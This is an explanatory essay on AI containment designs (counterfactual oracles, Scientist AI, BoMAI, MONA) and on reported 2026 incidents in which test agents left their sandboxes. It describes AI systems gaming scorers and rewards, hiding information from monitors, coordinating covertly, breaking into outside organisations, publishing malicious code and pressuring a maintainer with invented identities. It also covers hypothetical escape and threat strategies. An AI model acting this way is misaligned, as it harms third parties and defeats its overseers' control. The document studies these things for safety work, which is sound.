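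People often want a warning to predict what would happen if nobody read it. Engineers might ask the oracle whether a bridge will collapse so that they can prevent it. If the oracle predicts a collapse in March, they can close and repair the bridge, and the forecast then fails to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* calls such a forecast a self-negating prophecy.

The design is much less useful when people want to know what will happen if they follow the answer. Suppose doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, but would test it only after a favourable answer. When the answer is hidden, nobody runs the test, so the automated system has no result to score the answer against. The doctors would have to commit to testing the treatment even when the answer is hidden. A request for a plan to end an epidemic has the same problem, because nobody can carry out the plan while it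 is hidden.

Operators must also accept losing the hidden answers. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle can anticipate this. Its best answer is then a forecast for a world where people read the second oracle's answer, including any panic that answer causes. Operators would be most tempted to ask again for urgent warnings, when a missing answer matters most.

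*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to choose its answer, so operators would not have to hide any real answers. The drawback is that the forecast then depends on how well the system models a world without itself, and there are no real hidden answers to test this.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

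Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the simplest version, the list is "yes" and "no". Even if some answer would lead to the oracle's release, the oracle can't give it because it isn't on the list.

Suppose an investor lists 16 shares and asks which will perform best over the next week. When the week is over, an independent record of share prices gives the rank r of the oracle's choice, and the reward is:

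R = (16 − r) / 15

The best share earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

Some choices are harder to check. If a funder asks an oracle which of 16 research projects is most likely to succeed, and supports only that one, the funder has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also supporting a project picked at random from the list. The oracle's reward would then depend on how much better its choice turned out than the random one, even if that judgement was subjective.

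People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, so self-fulfilling answers become possible again. For example, investors might push up the price of whichever share it named. This does no harm to the forecast if the same share would have come first anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions with this property "top answer preserving". The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Sealing the reader in with the system until the system had received its reward could limit this effect.

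### Counting the bits

A choice from a list of n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a choice from 16 can carry up to 4 bits. A probability given to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry almost 10 bits.

The answers to a thousand questions with 16 options each can carry 4,000 bits, as much as 500 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for a short persuasive message or a small computer program. A list of options that is safe for one question may therefore be unsafe for a thousand if the oracle can plan across them. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a message over many answers.

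Using a new oracle for each question may not solve the problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain from being released.

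The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of how much harm it could do. A one-bit answer could start a war if a government asks whether to launch an attack.

### Objections to oracles

Both designs reduce an oracle's incentive to manipulate people, but a truthful answer can still be dangerous. For example, an oracle could correctly explain how to make a virus more infectious while following its rules. One response is to limit oracles to narrow subjects. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles that perform only mathematical computations, which would provide little information about viruses. The paper also warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such an oracle to manipulate its user.

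Users can undo some of the protection by acting on answers automatically. If a trading program buys whichever share the oracle names, the oracle is in effect managing money. A counterfactual oracle would still have no incentive to exploit this, but a mistaken answer would lead to a trade before anyone had reviewed it. Putting a person or a separate check between the answer and the action would help, though it would be slower.

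The effect of using several oracles depends on how people combine the answers. The Future of Humanity Institute report recommends asking several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all told it. Because each oracle answers the whole question, a disagreement shows that something is wrong. When each supplies only a fragment, as in the 10-bit example, there is no second answer to compare. The recommended check would also be weak if the oracles were near copies, because they might well tell the same lie.

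*Oracle AI* summarises a more basic objection, that a system cannot answer questions well without pursuing a goal. The argument is that very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so it needs a process to select the correct ones, and that process is an optimiser whose goal is accurate beliefs. Such a system might then have reason to acquire more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

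### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal tries to meet this objection through training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors introduced Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is meant to help with research, including research on building smarter AI safely, without acting as an agent. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible, with very little goal-directedness and very few affordances.

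*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its estimates are meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the evidence in the training data. Separate code, called the Scaffold, controls how the estimates are used.

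Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a finished superintelligence that wants to escape, and try to remove its reason or its means to do so. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about the world. Their method has two main parts.

One part changes the training data. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the data will record that a particular author made this claim on a particular date. "The drug is safe" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Likewise, the system treats a person's written plea not to die as evidence about that person instead of as text to imitate.

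The other part, consequence invariance, restricts the training process. Developers may not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause after release. If they observe those effects, they can add them to the data for a future training run, but they can't use them to correct the current run. The objection is right that training still optimises the Predictor, but it does so only to fit a fixed body of evidence. A version that could steer the world towards its own forecasts would gain no advantage from doing so.

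Scientist AI can also answer questions about the effects of publication, which a counterfactual oracle cannot. The Predictor treats publishing an answer as an action and estimates its effects. In the company example, it could report that publishing 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, and that publishing 10.5 would lead to a profit of 10.5. If several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice among self-fulfilling answers from the Predictor to the Scaffold but does not remove it.

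Before releasing one of the Predictor's answers, the Scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate how much that answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent without the answer and 1 per cent with it. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 99, or about tenfold. If the designers had set the limit at a fivefold increase, the system would withhold the answer. Unlike the earlier designs, this gives some protection against answers that are true but dangerous.

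### How strong the safety argument is

A Predictor that secretly favoured some outcome could underestimate harm and let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. Serious harm would usually require many false reassurances that fit together, and few of the possible Predictors would give them. Their main theorem states that:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

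When Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The argument for a small R seems reasonable for harms that need a long series of coordinated errors, but it doesn't cover a disaster that one bad answer could cause. C is harder to judge because, although consequence invariance removes any direct reward for causing harm, training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for example if a feature that improved forecasts also produced goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, but the theorem has to assume that it is.

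The theorem also relies on the training data for evidence of danger, so it offers no protection against a hazard the data do not reveal. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that other people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several Predictors to future work, so the objection about multiple oracles still applies. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one safeguard among several. In its example, an agent might propose a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent controls would provide further checks.

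### What exists so far

By late 2026 the public work on Scientist AI was still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the system that labels the training data but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. The evidence for the older designs is also limited. The experiment with 26 fictional companies confirmed that the counterfactual reward works as intended on a tiny network that could not manipulate anyone.

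LawZero has published some experiments on existing language models. In one, listed on its French research page, *Recherche*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity at a particular sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. The experiment did not test whether a Predictor trained on LawZero's principles would be honest.

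LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for the project, including money for computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seemed too likely to cause harm. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that Bengio said at LawZero's launch that such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. A small prototype could show that the training method works, but LawZero would have to train a Predictor on a similar scale to the most capable systems in order to guard them.

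## Boxed myopic AI: sealing the room and shortening the horizon

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) can earn a reward for a proof or a plan that someone has to read and judge. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. A person reads the system's answers and rewards them, but stays locked in a room with the computer until the system has received all its rewards for that session. A myopic agent counts only the rewards it receives within a short, fixed period.

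### How the room works

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means that it learns from experience which actions bring a higher numerical reward. It works in episodes, each with a fixed number of exchanges:

1. An operator enters the room and starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a message of limited length on a screen.
3. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
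4. If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining exchanges count as empty replies with a reward of 0.
5. Nothing more happens until an operator comes back and starts another episode.

A time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever. In an episode with m exchanges, BoMAI chooses its messages to maximise

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m]

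where r₁ is the reward for the first exchange, and so on. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum.

The safety argument is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot do anything there until the door opens. By then the computer has recorded every reward in the sum, so nothing the operator does outside can raise V. An agent that counted all its future rewards could gain by taking permanent control of whatever supplies them. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has no such reason to seek power outside the room.

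Suppose a mathematician goes in to ask for a proof. The episode has ten exchanges, and the table compares three plans open to BoMAI.

| Plan | Reward in this episode | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a good proof over all ten exchanges, earning 0.8 each time | 8 | The mathematician publishes the proof |
| After six exchanges, persuade the mathematician to leave and release a copy of BoMAI, which then gives itself full marks in every later episode | At most 6 | BoMAI escapes |
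| Explain the same proof, with wording that happens to cause harm once it is published | 8 | Harm |

BoMAI rejects the escape plan because all of the plan's rewards come in later episodes. The design removes the incentive to influence the world but gives BoMAI no reason to avoid doing so. The harmful wording therefore scores exactly as well as the harmless wording, and BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily.

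### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of weighted world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from the messages so far. After every exchange, BoMAI multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If one model gave the operator's reply a probability of 0.6 and another gave it 0.2, the first model's weight triples relative to the second's. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the model with the highest weight and plans as though it were true.

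To learn, it also has to try things it would not otherwise do. Random experiments can cause damage that nobody can undo, so BoMAI hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses the messages. The probability of doing so is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain is how much BoMAI expects the episode to change its weights, both for its world-models and for its models of the mentor.

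Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over all episodes. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each mentored episode reduces it. If p never fell below 1 per cent, the sum would grow without limit, so p has to approach zero, though it need not reach it. An agent that called its mentor with probability 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem and make about 14 calls on average in the first million episodes.

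Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for the results of both the mentor's choices and its own. It can then pick whichever earns more, so its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from shortfalls that shrink towards zero. They expect it to do far better than any person because it would learn much more from the same observations, but they offer this as speculation.

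### Why memory matters

BoMAI's rewards are fixed once the door opens, provided nobody changes the computer's memory afterwards. Its world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator types or as whatever number the memory holds later on. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. An agent using the stored-number model would have a reason to trick the mathematician into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory. It would be mistaken about its reward, but the attempt could still do harm.

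BoMAI therefore penalises models for the memory they use during an episode. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one. Its starting weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, needing 20 more cells reduces a model's starting weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be.

A model has to produce an episode's rewards before the episode ends. The stored-number model must therefore predict, within its limited memory, what the operator will do outside and how that will affect the computer. The typed-number model can treat the outside world as frozen and update it after the door opens.

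Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

### What the guarantees assume

The two main results, which each depend on several conditions, are that BoMAI comes to perform at least as well as its mentor and that it loses any reason to influence the outside world.

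| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| BoMAI's collections include the true world-model and the mentor's true way of acting | Its predictions may never become accurate, so neither result holds |
| The starting weights have finite entropy, a measure of total uncertainty | BoMAI may go on relying on the mentor, and the proof about performance breaks down |
| Among very accurate models, any that is not benign needs more memory than the true one | BoMAI may perform well while using a model in which outside influence pays |
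| The operator cannot affect the outside world before the door opens | Outside influence could raise the current reward, and an accurate model would reveal this |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | Neither result applies, because the machine may no longer be running BoMAI |

Designers can meet the entropy condition by choosing suitable weights. Including the true world-model makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside countless alternatives. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as a theoretical model whose safety features might carry over to practical systems.

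The evidence for the memory condition is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) relies, like the original paper, on ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, the three researchers took the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Networks for tasks with more variables were generally wider, from 8 units for a task with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24, but another task with 24 variables needed only 400. The smallest networks submitted may also be larger than necessary. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of that kind.

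They sketch a room made of a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus and the operator. They consider vibrations through the box's supports the hardest leak to stop, and think a large company could afford the design.

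Even if every condition holds, the theorem does not give a date by which BoMAI becomes safe or a value of β that is small enough. A more severe penalty also raises the proof's upper limit on the use of the mentor, because it shrinks the true world-model's starting weight, and the limit grows as that weight shrinks. A participant in the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objects that if the system became safe only by becoming very inefficient, its behaviour in the limit would be a poor guide to its earlier behaviour. The reply is that inefficiency does not seem to be what makes it safe.

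For the early period, Cohen and colleagues rely on a plausible but informal argument that is not part of their proof. Mentored episodes can quickly teach BoMAI that its rewards stop when the door opens, probably well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### What the operator carries out

The proof the mathematician leaves with could be dangerous even if it is correct, just as an oracle's truthful answer could be. It might contain a fast method for factoring large numbers, which criminals could use to break any encryption that relies on factoring being slow. BoMAI would have had no reason to cause this or to avoid it by choosing a different proof.

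The proof may also be wrong. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error. In *Can you give some intuitions about why the system uses a human*, a contributor suggests sending in a cancer researcher, who would test BoMAI's proposal outside and come back better able to judge the next one. Operators could also spend an episode asking why the last proposal would fail. Trial and error suits a mathematical proof, which others can check at leisure, but it is much riskier for the design of a dam, because a flood could be the first sign of a mistake.

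BoMAI might instead threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator would have to carry out the threat, but it helps less if BoMAI claims, truthfully or not, that an earlier visitor has already carried something dangerous out of the room.

Because BoMAI plans across a whole episode, it can also use one exchange to prepare for another. It might persuade the mathematician to accept a subtly faulty definition in the second exchange, then rely on that definition in the ninth. A shorter horizon would remove the reward for such preparation.

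### MONA: approval one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on working systems at Google DeepMind. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking. This is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and that needs at least two steps, none of which would achieve the result alone.

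In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises its reward now plus all its expected later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see in advance why those steps help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

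The experiments compared the two methods on three tasks. In the language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step could influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for the share of tests its code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. If the problem is to recognise prime numbers, for example, and every test uses a prime, code that always answers "yes" will pass. The prompt told the model to write incorrect solutions, so it began as a poor programmer and training had room to improve it.

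**Deciding on loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor rarely penalised. For example, the model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt.

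In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The agent could use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher measured reward, but worse code on independent tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
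| Loans | A score that was impossible without using nationality | About the best score possible without it |
| Box and camera | Hacked in 91.5% of runs, behaved as intended in 7.7% | Hacked in 0.0%, behaved as intended in 99.9% |

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the percentages for the camera task from neural-network results that the team had released, without repeating the training. For the loans, Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only the applicant's nationality. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

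### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In the coding task this was an advantage, because the measured reward was misleading. It becomes a loss when the overseer would not have understood the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers thought it was a blunder until the game was over. An overseer approving one move at a time would probably have discouraged it.

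BoMAI could likewise earn its reward for a proof that took a strange route, as long as the mathematician could check the finished proof. A MONA agent would learn to take that route only if the overseer could see where it was leading. This restriction protects the overseer from being misled over several steps, but it would make some correct proofs much harder to find.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Training with MONA only removes a reward for long-term scheming, so a model that learned to scheme elsewhere might still do so. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems that people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect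 and correct.

The overseer must also base its approval on a prediction, without seeing what the action led to. In one version of the loan task, the overseer passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and based its approval on the resulting decision. The agent learned to hint at nationality in a way the copy picked up, and the hacking returned. If the overseer bases its approval on the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

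In the most successful camera runs, approval came from a perfect calculation of what a well-behaved agent would do, which no real overseer could supply. Heath instead trained two simple classifiers to estimate the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps per run, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so longer training could either make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

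## The test-environment breaches of 2026

Nobody has built BoMAI's sealed room. AI companies instead test their systems in sandboxes, and in 2026 several systems reached the outside world from inside a sandbox. Most of the known cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where a developer gives an AI agent a hacking challenge to find out what it can do. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own by running commands and using software tools. Developers usually run these tests without some of the safeguards they add for customers, because those safeguards would hide the model's full ability. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else.

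### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, the agents had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages, which many sandboxes shared.

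The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent in training, set a task that needed the internet, tried and failed to get online through the package store. Other agents began leaving notes for one another there. |
| 26 May | By this date some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed at around the same time. |
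| 26 June – 4 July | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. |
| 5–7 July | After the store crashed, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw, which nobody had known about. |
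| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own research systems prompted an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. |

Other accounts start from different events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the incident from test runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July, and the attack from 11 July. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) dates the agents' first attempts to get online to around April, a month before the earliest attempt in OpenAI's report.

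The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI confirmed its involvement almost by accident, after it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while investigating the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

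Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to use the board.

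OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. On their account, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. On both accounts, the agents were pursuing a proxy objective, a passing score, after the underlying task had turned out to be very hard or impossible. Training had made this more likely. According to OpenAI's records, models had sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings in unintended ways, and such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

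Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI for an outside review. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact the text. Fortune (2026) reported that the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Two days later, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about evidence of a wider campaign than the company had admitted and reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

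By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. Agents had also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure".

### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the organisations,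 neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

The runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available, so no model had to break out of anything. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

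| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems that ran a malicious software package it had published | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
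| An internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the scene. Anthropic accepts that the model went further than it ideally should have, but regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

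That description fits the open connection better than it fits Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also finds it encouraging that only its newest model stopped, though it warns against drawing firm conclusions. The caution is justified, since each model faced a different scenario, which may explain the difference. The runs do show that a false description of the box can itself cause harm, because an agent told that everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back.

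### Meta, Google and OpenAI's later incidents

Second-hand accounts add Meta and Google. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among companies whose agents escaped test environments and reached real organisations between July and August. Green mentions that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into attacking some websites, which suggests that the company's own prompting played a part. These accounts are too brief to establish whether or how a box failed, so we can learn little from either case about how well boxes work.

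OpenAI disclosed another failure in late September. According to Green, the company paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described an internal research model that lost its approved connection and then tried to reach the internet by other means. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and the incident was unwanted behaviour rather than a containment failure.

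### A test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's, and it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

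In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

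AISI's sandboxes separated these agents from its internal systems, and none of them tried to break through, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. Only their instructions restricted what they did in the outside world, so they did not escape from a box. The instructions named the networks they could attack but, as OpenAI notes in its account of the test, did not explain how they could and could not use the internet. The study therefore tested how agents behave when no barrier prevents them from acting on the world, and could not show whether a barrier would have contained them.

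The 19 out-of-bounds actions give some idea of how much a barrier would have had to stop. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The shares of runs affected, about 21 and 3 per cent, are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Faulty prompts led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, but others went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

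### How the boxes failed

OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the package store because they needed it for ordinary work, but they also used it to communicate with each other and to escape, which no one had intended. Older writing on boxing had anticipated the general problem. The Future of Humanity Institute's report on oracles preferred plain walls to advanced locks, and a package store connected to other computers gives an agent far more to exploit than a wall does. The report also wanted to prevent oracles from communicating. It was concerned with a superintelligence, but OpenAI's agents communicated and escaped with abilities well short of that.

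Anthropic's boxes were open from the start, whereas most of the older arguments are about whether a system could escape a sealed box. Cohen and colleagues came closest to planning for an open one, since BoMAI's room would detect a leak and destroy the computer. Anthropic had no equivalent check on its partner's environments. It now says that testing every route to the internet before the runs and watching the logs during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

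Staff can also receive a warning and let the system keep running. OpenAI's staff saw agents online in May and traced an alert to ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the crash in July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in monitoring and governance. Bostrom meant his tripwires to shut a system down, but after these alerts the decision rested with people who did not yet understand what they were seeing.

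The AI-box game does not cover this kind of failure, because it assumes a gatekeeper who reads every message and can fail only by being persuaded. No agent in these incidents talked a developer into releasing it. The nearest parallel is the software maintainer in AISI's test, who was a kind of gatekeeper and did not give in. Ordinary software faults and human mistakes were enough to cause the breaches, so explaining them does not require the claim that containment is impossible in principle.

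### Would better boxes have held?

Some people think the companies just built bad boxes. A reader commenting on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, argues that researchers can contain advanced agents during experiments but have used the wrong tools and methods. Another reader asks what happened to firewalls. Much about the incidents supports this view. Anthropic's agents had an open connection. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same login for the package store, and Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt the system after the July crash without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks.

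OpenAI repaired the store and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet through a flaw nobody knew about. Better maintenance would not have closed this route, but removing the store would have.

Episodes like this lead others to expect capable agents to find whatever gap remains. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* argues that even a controlled environment can contain unintended paths, and that a capable and persistent agent may find one. There is some evidence that newer models look harder for them. According to OpenAI's account, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a model that was supposed to share its results only on an internal channel spent about an hour finding a way to post them on a public site, a step at which earlier models had given up. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal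 capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

The fact that a box held one model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold the next. The breaches do not show that every box has a gap, however, because all the agents that got out had some connection to a wider network. It is also hard to say how often sandboxes hold. Anthropic found only six bad runs among 141,006, but that figure does not separate agents that a barrier stopped from agents that never looked for a way out.

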